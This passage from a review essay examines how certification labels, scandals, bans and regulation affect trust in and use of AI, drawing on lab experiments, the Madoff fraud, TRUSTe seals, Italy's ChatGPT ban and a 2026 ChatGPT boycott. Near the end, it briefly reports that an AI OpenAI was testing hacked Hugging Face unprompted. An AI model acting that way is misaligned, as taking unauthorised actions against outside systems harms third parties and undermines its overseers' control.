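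This weakens both the argument that certificates cause overtrust and the argument for using them. If warnings can lower trust without protecting people, seals can presumably raise trust without making people more careless. The comparison isn't exact, because a sycophantic chatbot influences people by being pleasant to talk to, which a warning doesn't change. An AI that identifies bacteria doesn't influence people this way, so a label may have more effect there.

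### What short online tasks leave out

In an experiment, people see a certificate once and use the AI for a short time, often with an error rate high enough for them to notice, whereas real systems may fail rarely. If a certified system fails 1% of the time, a user who checks every answer has a 63% chance of finding at least one error in 100 tasks. If the certificate leads her to check only a quarter of the answers, the chance drops to 22%. Less vigilant users are therefore less likely to see the errors that would make them vigilant again. The finding that experience soon outweighs the certificate may hold only for systems whose failures are frequent and easy to see. It probably doesn't hold for misuse of personal data, which users may never discover.

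*Verified, not generated* points out that a certification label can stay in place after the checking behind it has become superficial, which could happen because AI produces new material faster than people can check it or because an update changes how the model behaves. Students whom the label had made less vigilant would then be worse off than if they had never seen it. The paper recommends recording who checked what, and when.

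The Digital Trust Label is valid for three years, with two audits in that time, while AI companies now release new models every few months. OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*, a summary of interviews with 15 AI experts and 15 lay users, reports that the experts wanted certifiers to recheck a system after every update, but the lay users preferred an annual check. The lay users also viewed certification more favourably, so they may be more likely to be reassured by a certificate and less likely to ask whether it still applies.

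Participants in these experiments also had little to lose. The people who invested an imaginary €100,000 received about €3 for taking part, whatever they chose. With real savings at stake, they might have read the certificate more closely, or ignored it and looked at the fees. Tausch and colleagues plan a follow-up with real incentives and a fuller explanation of what a proof guarantees.

The person who reads the certificate often won't be the person who uses the AI. Papakonstantinou and colleagues concede that certification may not change behaviour if buyers don't care enough about it, but respond that market and policy conditions helped make certificates effective in other industries. Tausch and colleagues suggest that professional buyers, such as those choosing software for banks, might respond to a proof that means little to the public. If so, certificates would affect adoption mainly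 through purchasing departments. Staff would then receive a tool with a seal whether or not they trusted the issuer, and the seal could still affect how carefully they checked the tool's output.

None of these experiments let people decline the AI and then recorded how those who accepted it used it. If certificates mostly attract users who trust the issuer and check the AI less than others do, these experiments would not show this.

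## Laboratory markets with hidden quality and hidden risk

Laboratory markets, unlike most experiments with certificates, let people refuse to use AI. In one such experiment, labels helped people avoid bad AI systems but didn't lead them to use AI more. In another, people were as willing to use AI with a known 30% risk of a data leak as with no such risk, but many refused when the size of the risk was unclear.

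### Why an AI system is like a used car

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained how hidden quality can shrink a market or destroy it. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad car. Suppose used cars are worth anything from €0 to €20,000 to their owners, with all values equally common, and any buyer would value a car 50% more than its owner does. Every car should then change hands. But buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, so all cars must have the same price. At €10,000, only owners whose cars are worth less than that want to sell. Those cars are worth €5,000 on average to their owners and €7,500 to buyers, so nobody buys. If the price falls, the owners of the better cars withdraw them, so the remaining cars are still worth less to buyers than the price, and no car sells. Akerlof counts the loss of honest trade as a cost of dishonesty, on top of what cheated buyers lose, and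 argues that government intervention can sometimes make everyone better off.

AI developers also know more than their customers about how often a system fails. The owner of a bad car finds out when it breaks down, but someone who asks a chatbot whether she may sublet her flat may never learn that the answer was wrong. Economists use the term credence goods for products, such as medical treatment, that buyers can't judge even after using them. According to *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), customers in such markets can't discipline sellers by choosing better ones, and liability rules are hard to enforce because customers often can't prove fraud or negligence.

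Biermann, Horton and Walter (2025), in *Advised by an Algorithm*, tested whether people can judge an algorithm by using it. They asked 1,263 people to guess how many dots a picture contained, first alone and then with an algorithm's estimate. The algorithm counted only samples from the edges, where there were fewer dots, so its estimates were much too low. *Algorithmic advice as a credence good*, an earlier version of the study, concludes that people could not verify the algorithm's quality. People who were told how the algorithm worked followed it less but guessed no better. People who saw the correct number after each of the 16 rounds followed it less and guessed better, but many users of real AI systems never see the correct answer.

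### Choosing among ten AI systems

In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built a market with hidden quality for 330 people recruited online. Each person made 30 decisions, ten each on whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was fake. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Either way, a correct decision earned 30 coins, worth about 10 cents. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Based on earlier studies, the researchers assumed that people deciding alone would be right 55% of the time.

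Participants learned after each decision whether it was right. But the pool of systems was new every time, so they couldn't find a good system and stay with it. They could learn from experience only how common bad systems were.

The researchers randomly assigned people to markets where three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. In each market, some people saw only the systems' names, and others also saw a label giving each system's test accuracy, about 65% or about 90%. Every good system had a 90% label, but so did a third of the bad ones, just as a real system can do well on a benchmark and badly on new cases. This made six groups of 50 people. A seventh group of 30 people, in the market with nine bad systems, also saw the quality of each system's training data, which identified the one good system with certainty.

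Erlei and colleagues compared people's choices with those of someone who cares only about expected earnings and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. With six bad systems and no labels, she has a 40% chance of picking a good one. Her pick is right 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 15% = 45% of the time, so she should decide alone. With labels, she can rule out the four systems with low labels. Four of the remaining six are good, so her pick is right 65% of the time and she should delegate. By the same reasoning, she should always delegate when three systems are bad. When nine are bad, she should delegate only if she knows which system is good.

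The next table compares the odds implied by the design with what people did.

| | 3 bad systems | 6 bad systems | 9 bad systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a system picked at random | 68% | 45% | 23% |
| Accuracy of a system picked at random from those with high labels | 81% | 65% | 34% |
| Decisions people delegated (with and without labels combined) | 60% | 48% | 33% |
| Share of delegated decisions that went to bad systems, without labels | 32% | 57% | 92% |
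| Share of delegated decisions that went to bad systems, with labels | 6% | 35% | 85% |
| Share expected from picking at random among high labels | 13% | 33% | 75% |

People delegated less when bad systems were more common, but they still used AI too little when it was mostly good and too much when it was mostly bad. Among people without labels, those who delegated every decision in the market with three bad systems got about 2.4 more right out of ten than equally able people who delegated none. In the market with nine bad systems, those who delegated every decision got about three fewer right.

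Their beliefs followed the same pattern. When asked how many of the ten systems were bad, people guessed too high in the market with three bad systems and too low in the other two, and their guesses did not improve significantly over time. People who had no idea would tend to guess about five, which would produce this pattern. Vague distrust can therefore make people too suspicious of a good market and too trusting of a bad one.

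### What the labels changed

Labels helped people choose better systems. People with labels got 1.2 more decisions right out of ten than people without them when the market had three bad systems, and 0.8 more when it had six. Labels also made up for about two thirds of the loss from doubling the number of bad systems.

But labels made no detectable difference to how often people delegated. They also didn't change who delegated, since people responded to them in much the same way whether they were good or bad at the tasks. The labels therefore improved reliance without a selection effect. The evidence is less clear for the market with three bad systems. There the estimated odds of delegating were about 80% higher with labels, though this difference could be due to chance. The share of people who delegated all ten decisions in a task was also 16 percentage points higher with labels. Since most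 systems in that market were good, this was a sensible response for most people.

Erlei and colleagues conclude that people used the labels less effectively as bad systems became more common. By their measure, the share of delegated decisions that went to bad systems was 15 points too high in the market with six bad systems and 55 points too high in the market with nine. They seem to have compared people's choices with the share of misleadingly labelled systems in the whole pool, which was 20% and 30% respectively. But people had to choose among the systems with high labels, and a third of those were bad in the first market and three quarters in the second. Compared with those shares, people's choices were about one point too high in the first market and ten points too high in the second. The labels became less informative, and people's ability to use them declined much less than Erlei and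 colleagues conclude.

When nine systems were bad, people who saw the labels would have done best to ignore the AI. Even a system with a high label would be right only 34% of the time, compared with 55% expected for a person deciding alone. Yet people delegated about a third of their decisions, with or without labels. A 90% label looks the same in a good market and a bad one, so people need to know how often systems with such labels fail.

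### Good systems that people left unused

The 30 people who could identify the good system delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, although 92% of the decisions they did delegate went to systems that were right nine times out of ten. They got about three more decisions in ten right than people in the same market who saw only names. But they earned an average of 147 coins (about 18%) less than if they had always delegated to the good system.

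Risk aversion can't explain this, because anyone who prefers more money to less is better off with a 90% chance of winning 30 coins than a 55% chance. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have overestimated their own ability, wanted to stay in control, or distrusted AI even when they had full information about it. The experiment did not measure these motives. Across all groups, people who were more familiar with the tasks or more interested in technology delegated less, which fits overconfidence better than fear of AI.

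Low stakes may also have mattered. The average loss was about 50 cents over 30 decisions, and some people may have been happy to pay that to do the tasks themselves. The researchers tested full disclosure only in the worst market, where people who could see that nine of the ten systems were bad may have become wary of the tenth. If people in a better market also left good systems unused, it would show that hidden quality is only part of the reason people avoid AI.

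### A known risk and an unclear one

In their other experiment, *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei and colleagues hid the size of a risk instead of the quality of a product. The 610 participants chose between two baskets of goods in an imaginary online shop. The standard basket was worth 20 coins and the AI-personalised one 35, at 50 coins to the dollar. To get the personalised basket, people had to share three facts about themselves. These data might leak to another seller's pricing algorithm, which would charge them 30 coins more for a product in the next stage.

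Half the participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, and the other half knew only that it was between 10% and 50%. Economists call the first case risk and the second ambiguity. The experiment also varied what was at stake across three groups. The first group shared their sex, age and income range. The second shared the results of short tests of their patience, generosity and attitude to risk. The third shared the same personal details as the first, but instead of a leak faced a lottery with the same chance of a 30-coin charge. Because all three groups faced the same financial risk, any difference between them must come from people's feelings about the leak itself.

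Someone who cared only about money should have accepted the AI in almost every case. At a 30% chance, the expected charge is 9 coins, less than the 15 coins gained. At 50%, it is 15 coins, so she would break even.

When people knew the odds, about half of each group accepted the AI. When the odds were unclear, 56% of the lottery group accepted it, compared with 42% of people who shared their test results and 34% of people who shared personal details. The 22-point gap between the lottery and personal-details groups is unlikely to be random variation, but the gap between the lottery and test-results groups only just reached statistical significance. Across all three groups, 52% accepted the AI when they knew the odds and 44% when they didn't, about the smallest difference the experiment could distinguish from random variation.

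Adoption fell only when people faced a possible leak and didn't know how likely it was. The lottery group accepted the AI at least as often when the odds were vague, and a possible leak didn't reduce adoption when people knew the odds. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people who don't know the odds imagine the worst. At a 30% chance of a leak, a person gains 6 coins on average from accepting the AI, so she refuses only if her dislike of a possible leak outweighs that gain. At 40% she gains 3 coins, and at 50% she gains nothing, so even a slight dislike is enough to make her refuse. In a questionnaire afterwards, people who had faced a possible leak reported feeling more betrayed than people who had faced the lottery, by about one point on a five-point scale. These feelings were equally strong whether or not people had known the odds, even though the leak lowered adoption only when they hadn't.

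This suggests that distrust in AI governance could reduce AI use in a way the participation model leaves out. In that model, distrust raises p, a person's estimate of the chance of a bad result. But two people who both put the chance at about 30% can behave differently if only one is sure of it. Someone who thinks nobody is in charge can't form as definite an idea of the risk as someone who believes that a regulator investigates leaks and publishes the numbers, so she can more easily imagine the worst. The link to governance is an inference, because the experiment did not mention regulators or measure trust in them. In the Dutch data on shareholders, a general dislike of unclear odds explained little of the link between trust and investing. But in the shopping experiment, unclear odds also mattered little unless the bad outcome felt like a betrayal.

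The effect may not last. In a second round, with a new shop and a new AI system, people who faced a possible leak were no less likely to accept the AI than the lottery group. By then they had learned whether their data had leaked in the first round. Erlei and colleagues report that people whose data had leaked were much more likely to use the AI in the second round, and suggest that people may get used to leaks. A simpler explanation is that only people who had accepted the AI in the first round could suffer a leak, and they were probably more willing to accept it again.

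Before the second round, people could bid for a privacy label that removed any chance of a leak. A bid above 15 coins made no financial sense, because the AI was worth only 15 coins more than the standard basket. The average bid was 17.7 coins among people who had accepted the AI and 13.6 among those who had refused it. These bids suggest strong demand for certainty, but people could bid anything from 0 to 30, so random bids would also have averaged 15. Better evidence is that people raised their bids by about 3 to 4 coins after learning that their data had leaked, while people who lost the lottery hardly changed theirs.

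In the second round, 80% of people with the label used the AI, compared with 43% of people without it. Part of this gap exists because people who wanted the AI bid more for the label. One in five people with the label still refused the AI, although it would have earned them 15 more coins at no risk. Some people in the market with ten systems also avoided AI after the researchers had removed the danger.

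### Information or reassurance

Both experiments suggest that oversight works better when it gives people facts they can act on than when it simply tells them AI is safe. The accuracy labels worked because they differed between products, which let people avoid bad systems. In the shop, people who knew the leak risk was 30% accepted the AI as often as people who faced no risk of a leak. A regulator that published a definite leak rate, even a high one, might therefore deter fewer people than a regulator that gave vague assurances. The rate would have to come from real measurements.

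For a label to be useful, people also need to know how often it is wrong. In the three markets, a system with a high accuracy label had an 88%, 67% or 25% chance of being good. An inspector who reported how many labelled systems later failed in use would tell people which market they were in. Biermann and colleagues' finding about the dots suggests that feedback on whether the AI was right would also be useful. They note that the human oversight article in the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act covers measures such as training and explanation but not feedback.

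These experiments are much simpler than real markets, in ways that probably make labels look better than they would be in practice. The labels cost nothing, nobody cheated to get one, and the share of bad systems that carried a high label was fixed and public. The bad systems were also unrealistically bad. They were right on only 15% of yes-or-no questions, so a user would do well to take the opposite of their advice. A real system that was right 60% of the time would be harder to recognise as bad.

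Participants also could not check the AI's work. Once they delegated a decision, it was final, so the experiment can't show whether labels make people less vigilant. In the shop, the leak raised a price by 60 cents and did not expose anyone's data to a stranger. Real leaks can do harm that is hard to predict, which may make people respond more strongly to unclear odds.

The biggest omission from Erlei and colleagues' market is sellers' behavior. Akerlof's market collapses because the owners of good cars withdraw them, but here the mix of good and bad systems never changed. Real developers could improve their products to earn a better label, or learn to do well only on the test. Erlei and colleagues cite evidence of both responses in other industries. Restaurants became cleaner when they had to display hygiene grades, while published scores for healthcare providers led some to be more selective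 about which patients they treated.

Developers could also stay silent about bad results. People in Pfeuffer's experiments with product labels did not assume the worst of sellers who disclosed nothing, although theory predicts that buyers would and that silence would therefore fail.

Adding real sellers would show which of these responses is most common. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes a market in which some participants play experts and others play their customers. The market runs first without rules, then with rules that either let customers verify what they receive or hold the experts liable for it. A version in which participants play AI developers could show whether disclosure rules lead them to build better systems or only to get better labels.

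## Real events: scandals, bans, seals and new rules

Customers in real markets can lose their savings instead of 50 cents, and sellers can change what they offer. Researchers have measured how a major fraud changed the behaviour of investment advisers' clients. They have also studied what happened when one country lost access to an AI chatbot, but they know much less about how scandals and new rules change the use of AI.

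### Investors who lived near Madoff's victims

Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the NASDAQ stock exchange, ran a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones. It collapsed in December 2008, and a court later ordered $17 billion in restitution. Some of his clients must have stopped investing because their money was gone. To separate that from a loss of trust, *Trust Busting* (Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker, 2018) studied people who had not invested with him but lived near people who had.

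Gurun and colleagues took the names and addresses of about 10,000 victims from court documents. They then followed 3,951 investment advisers from 2006 to 2010, leaving out 2008 and any firm that had allegedly invested with Madoff. About half of the advisers had, on average, at least one victim in the ZIP codes of their offices. They compared the change in these advisers' assets after the fraud with the change at other advisers in the same state. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a falling stock market.

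Advisers near victims managed about 6.7% less money than they otherwise would have, and their number of client accounts fell by a similar percentage. Advisers with clients in the worst-affected regions were over 40% more likely to go out of business. Bank branches in ZIP code areas with victims gained about 4% in deposits, an effect that disappeared within about ten miles. The withdrawals had not reversed four years later.

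The gap was slightly larger, at 7.0% to 7.6%, when Gurun and colleagues matched advisers on the age, income, wealth and religion of the surrounding population. They did this because the fraud came to light during a financial crisis, and Madoff had sought out older and wealthier investors, many of them Jewish, whose communities might have retreated further from risk in any crisis. The two groups of advisers had also followed the same path before December 2008. This is better evidence than the Dutch survey that trust affects investing, because the fraud changed people's trust and their investments changed afterwards.

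Gurun and colleagues estimate that clients withdrew about $363 billion across all advisers, over 20 times the restitution. That total is less certain than the 6.7% figure because it assumes that withdrawals rose in proportion to victims per head in the states where an adviser had clients.

At least 27% of the money went into bank deposits, and the researchers could not trace the rest. The investors who moved money into deposits stayed in finance with a different provider but gave up the higher returns of riskier assets. Guiso and colleagues' model predicts this move into the safe asset when p, the perceived chance of being cheated, rises.

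An outside analyst had given Madoff's regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, evidence of the fraud from 2000 onwards, but the commission did not act until Madoff's son turned him in. Gallup polls showed that better-off and college-educated people in exposed areas lost more confidence in the criminal justice system than similar people elsewhere. Yet many investors moved their money to banks, where a different federal body insures it. They may have wanted an overseer that pays when something goes wrong, as well as inspecting.

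Advisers who hold clients' assets directly can steal them much more easily than those who don't. The estimates point to clients leaving these advisers more readily, but this could be due to chance, and Gurun and colleagues suggest that clients may not have understood the difference between the two kinds of adviser. Advisers who also helped clients plan their finances lost about three quarters less to withdrawals than the others. People seem to have stayed with advisers they knew well, whether or not those advisers were safer. After an AI scandal, people might similarly keep the chatbot they use every day and drop the tools they hardly know.

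### A seal that attracted the wrong websites

In the 2000s, websites could buy a privacy seal to reassure visitors. The best known came from TRUSTe, and both Microsoft and eBay displayed it. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether sites with seals deserved more trust. He used data from SiteAdvisor and sat on the company's advisory board. SiteAdvisor's software signed up to each site with a new email address to count the junk mail that followed, installed the site's programs to look for spyware, and checked for scams and links to other bad sites. The study covered about half a million of the most visited sites.

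| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference was smaller but still statistically significant among sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, which can fail more of SiteAdvisor's tests.

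A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. The opposite was true of TRUSTe's seal, which about 0.17% of trustworthy sites held, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. Economists call this adverse selection. A site that visitors have reason to avoid can gain more from a seal than one with a good reputation, so it has more reason to apply. If the certifier hardly checks, it can get the seal just as easily.

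TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices. It charged them up to $7,999 a year, so it lost a fee whenever it refused one. Between January 2003 and the time of the study, it received 3,416 complaints from users and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything.

The share of untrustworthy sites among seal holders rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. The 2006 figure is below 5.4%, probably because it includes less popular sites. Edelman had no data on how sites behaved in 1998, so he judged early members by their later conduct. He suggests that the respectable founding members gave the seal a good reputation, which worse sites could then exploit until users noticed.

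TRUSTe (2006) disputed the finding when it first circulated, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful one had to change its policies, practices or website first. Both sides could be right, because a certifier can improve every site that applies and still end up with worse sites than average if the applicants were bad enough to begin with. Edelman's comparison therefore shows what visitors should have inferred from the seal, not how certification changed the sites. SiteAdvisor also tested for things that TRUSTe's rules did not cover, such as spyware in downloads. Visitors who took a privacy seal as a promise of safe software read too much into it, as people may have done with the Swiss AI label.

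BBBOnLine, a rival run by the Better Business Bureau, was stricter. Applicants had to belong to a local bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and follow about three dozen rules. Only three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, a clearly better record than TRUSTe's but perhaps no better than that of sites without a seal. If its members had been average, about seven would have been untrustworthy, and chance would produce three or fewer about 7% of the time. Edelman's regressions also showed no statistically significant advantage.

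Strictness also kept the scheme small. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates and had a backlog of applications, and it later stopped accepting new applications. A certifier of AI systems would also have to choose between being strict and certifying many systems.

Edelman did not observe how visitors behaved. But he cites research on comparison shopping sites, where merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers, and he notes that hundreds of companies paid to renew TRUSTe's seal every year, so visitors probably did respond to it. Anyone who took less care on a site because of TRUSTe's seal faced about twice the danger found on sites without it.

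### Italy loses ChatGPT for four weeks

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, arguing that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train the chatbot. The service returned in late April, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns.

Many Italians looked for a way around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked searches for VPNs, which make a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day after the ban, these searches were 52 points higher on Google's 100-point index than expected from the pattern in other EU countries. The increase faded over the next three days, perhaps because people had found what they needed. Use of unlisted entry points to Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, was about 9% higher that week.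 These figures don't measure how many people got back into ChatGPT, and many employers forbid such tools.

The ban's effect on work is less clear, because three analyses of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, reached different results. Kreitmeir and Raschky first studied about 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France, and found that Italians who listed an organisation were about 50% less likely to release software in the first two working days. Their replacement paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), compared over 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain during the four working days before and after the ban. They found no overall effect on output, although Italians resolved fewer of the bugs and requests that users had reported.

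Less experienced programmers in Italy did better during the ChatGPT ban. On a given day they were about 2 percentage points more likely to produce something, on a base of 23%, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's faulty code may have been slowing beginners down, because they are the least able to spot its errors. If so, the ban briefly reduced overreliance. But ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction, and GitHub's records don't show who was using it.

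Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same ban over four months, with 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal. Losing ChatGPT lowered programmers' output by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. In their study, beginners gained the most output from having ChatGPT, which contradicts the newer paper by Kreitmeir and Raschky. The longer study is probably the better guide to how much the tool helped, since four days just before Easter is a short time in a software project. But its evidence is about a chatbot from early 2023, which made many more programming mistakes than current ones.

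This is weak evidence about trust, because a loss of trust would make some people stop wanting the tool, while a ban takes it from everyone, including those who trust it completely. The change in output therefore measures the value of access. The rush for VPNs shows that a regulator's public warning about privacy did not deter everyone, but people who ignore a warning are not representative of the public.

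ChatGPT's return to Italy would have made a better test of visible oversight. A regulator had examined the service, demanded answers and let it back in, which might have reassured Italians who had stayed away. Testing this would require comparing the number of Italian users before and after the ban with the same figures for France. If Italian use had risen above its earlier trend, the review might have drawn people in, although a month of headlines about ChatGPT could have had the same effect. The GitHub studies did not count ChatGPT's users.

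### American states with AI laws

Much of the law on AI in the United States comes from the states, so researchers can compare them. In *State-Level AI Laws May Drive Adoption of AI Tools*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Nonnecke (2025) compared the number of AI laws in effect in each state with how often people there searched Google for three chatbots. The correlation was 0.42 for ChatGPT, 0.45 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini. She concludes that state laws do not hinder interest in AI tools and may help drive their adoption.

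The figures are evidence against the idea that state laws have frightened away large numbers of people, but they provide very little support for the idea that the laws attract users. Nonnecke names California, Colorado and Connecticut as active in AI lawmaking, and these are rich states with many graduates. People there would search for chatbots more than people elsewhere even without these laws. Their legislators also have more reason to regulate AI, because more of their voters build it, use it or worry about it. Nonnecke lists technology industries and digital infrastructure among the possible causes, but her correlations don't control for them.

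A hidden cause wouldn't need to be especially strong. If a state's wealth and technical skill had a correlation of 0.65 with both its number of AI laws and its searches for ChatGPT, they would produce a correlation of about 0.42 (0.65 × 0.65) between laws and searches, even if the laws had no effect on searches. With only 50 states, the estimate is also imprecise, and the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.63.

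The causation could also be reversed, with heavy chatbot use prompting legislators to act. Searches are also only a rough sign of use, because people who open ChatGPT through its app don't search for it, and people who have read about a scandal may search for ChatGPT without wanting to use it.

Few people know of any AI law in their country, so the laws probably reassure few of them. A better study would test whether searches rose more in each state after a law took effect than in similar states that passed none. If Californians were already searching more than other Americans before their state's first AI law, the law cannot be the reason.

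### The boycott of ChatGPT in 2026

The clearest recent case of people punishing an AI company began at the end of February 2026. After Anthropic declined to work with the Pentagon, OpenAI replaced it on a deal worth up to $200 million, and users called for a boycott, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*.

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) uses estimates from the app analytics company Sensor Tower. On Saturday 28 February, the number of Americans deleting the ChatGPT app rose by 295% from the day before, and one-star reviews rose by 775%. On 2 March, Americans downloaded Claude more often than ChatGPT for the first time. But ChatGPT's daily users in the US were only 2% below the previous week.

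A large percentage rise in deletions can mean only a small loss of users, because few people delete an app on a normal day. Deletions ran at three times their usual rate over the first four days. If 0.2% of users normally delete the app each day, tripling that rate for four days would remove an extra 1.6% of users.

Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a series of monthly briefs from another analytics company, covers a longer period. It gives each app's share of daily US users among the leading chatbot apps.

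| | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 45.3% | 42% | 38.7% | 38.1% |
| Claude | 1.5% | about 4% | 10% | 13.1% |

ChatGPT's share, which had been 57% the previous August, fell by 3.3 points in March, the month of the boycott. It had fallen by just as much in February, almost all of it before the boycott began. The boycott's effect is therefore hard to see in ChatGPT's decline, which was already under way as people took up Google's Gemini. It is easier to see in Claude's growth. Apptopia estimates that Claude's daily users rose by 167% in March, though some of that could be due to the publicity or to a new feature that let people import what another chatbot had stored about them.

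People did not respond by giving up chatbots. According to Apptopia, chatbots had 3.8% more total daily users in April than in February. If the market shares cover the same apps as that total, ChatGPT had lost about 6% of its February users by April. That loss would equal about a quarter of Claude's gain, so most of Claude's new users must have come from other apps, started using chatbots for the first time, or added Claude while keeping ChatGPT.

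Switching provider in this way resembles the move from advisers to banks, but it can fade. Claude's share of the traffic that chatbots send to other websites more than doubled in March to 2.91%, then slipped to 2.66% in April, according to the web analytics company Statcounter (TechRadar, 2026).

The boycott is an imperfect test of distrust in AI governance. Many of the people who left probably objected to military work and did not think ChatGPT had become more likely to harm them, so p in the participation model would not have changed for them. They were more like shoppers who avoid a brand on principle. The data also count only who opened which app, so they can't show whether people who stayed with ChatGPT checked its answers more carefully, or whether people who moved to Claude checked less carefully because they thought better of its maker.

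### After the break-in at Hugging Face

When a company loses control of its AI, people have a more direct reason to doubt those overseeing it. In July 2026, an AI that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling it to. Hugging Face's chief executive called the attack "very weird and unprecedented" (CBS News, *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI*, 2026). Nobody appears to have published data on whether people used AI less, or more carefully, as a result.

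Any fall among ordinary chatbot users was probably small, because an incident during a test gave people who use ChatGPT for recipes no new reason to expect bad recipes. The incident might matter more to companies deciding whether to let AI agents act on company systems, where an unauthorised action could be expensive and hard to detect.

Even a large effect would be hard to isolate, because the news reached everyone at about the same time. Madoff's fraud was also national news, but his victims lived in particular places, so Gurun and colleagues could compare those places with others. The nearest equivalent here would be to check whether companies that stored models on Hugging Face cut back on AI agents more than similar companies that used another host.

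California's lawsuit against OpenAI is a more ambiguous event because it may lower people's trust in the company while raising their confidence that someone is holding it to account. A change in use in either direction would therefore be hard to interpret. Asking people about their trust and their confidence before and after such a case would help separate the two effects.

The EU's AI Act offers a better comparison because its obligations take effect in stages on fixed dates, while Switzerland and Britain are outside the EU. The comparison could still miss an effect if AI companies make the same changes in every country or if most people don't notice when the rules take effect. Rules that change what users see on screen would be the easiest to study.

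Researchers could also measure vigilance this way. Chatbots often link to their sources, and the companies that run them can record how often users open those links. If that rate fell in the EU after a visible new rule but held steady in Switzerland, that would suggest the rule had made people check answers less.
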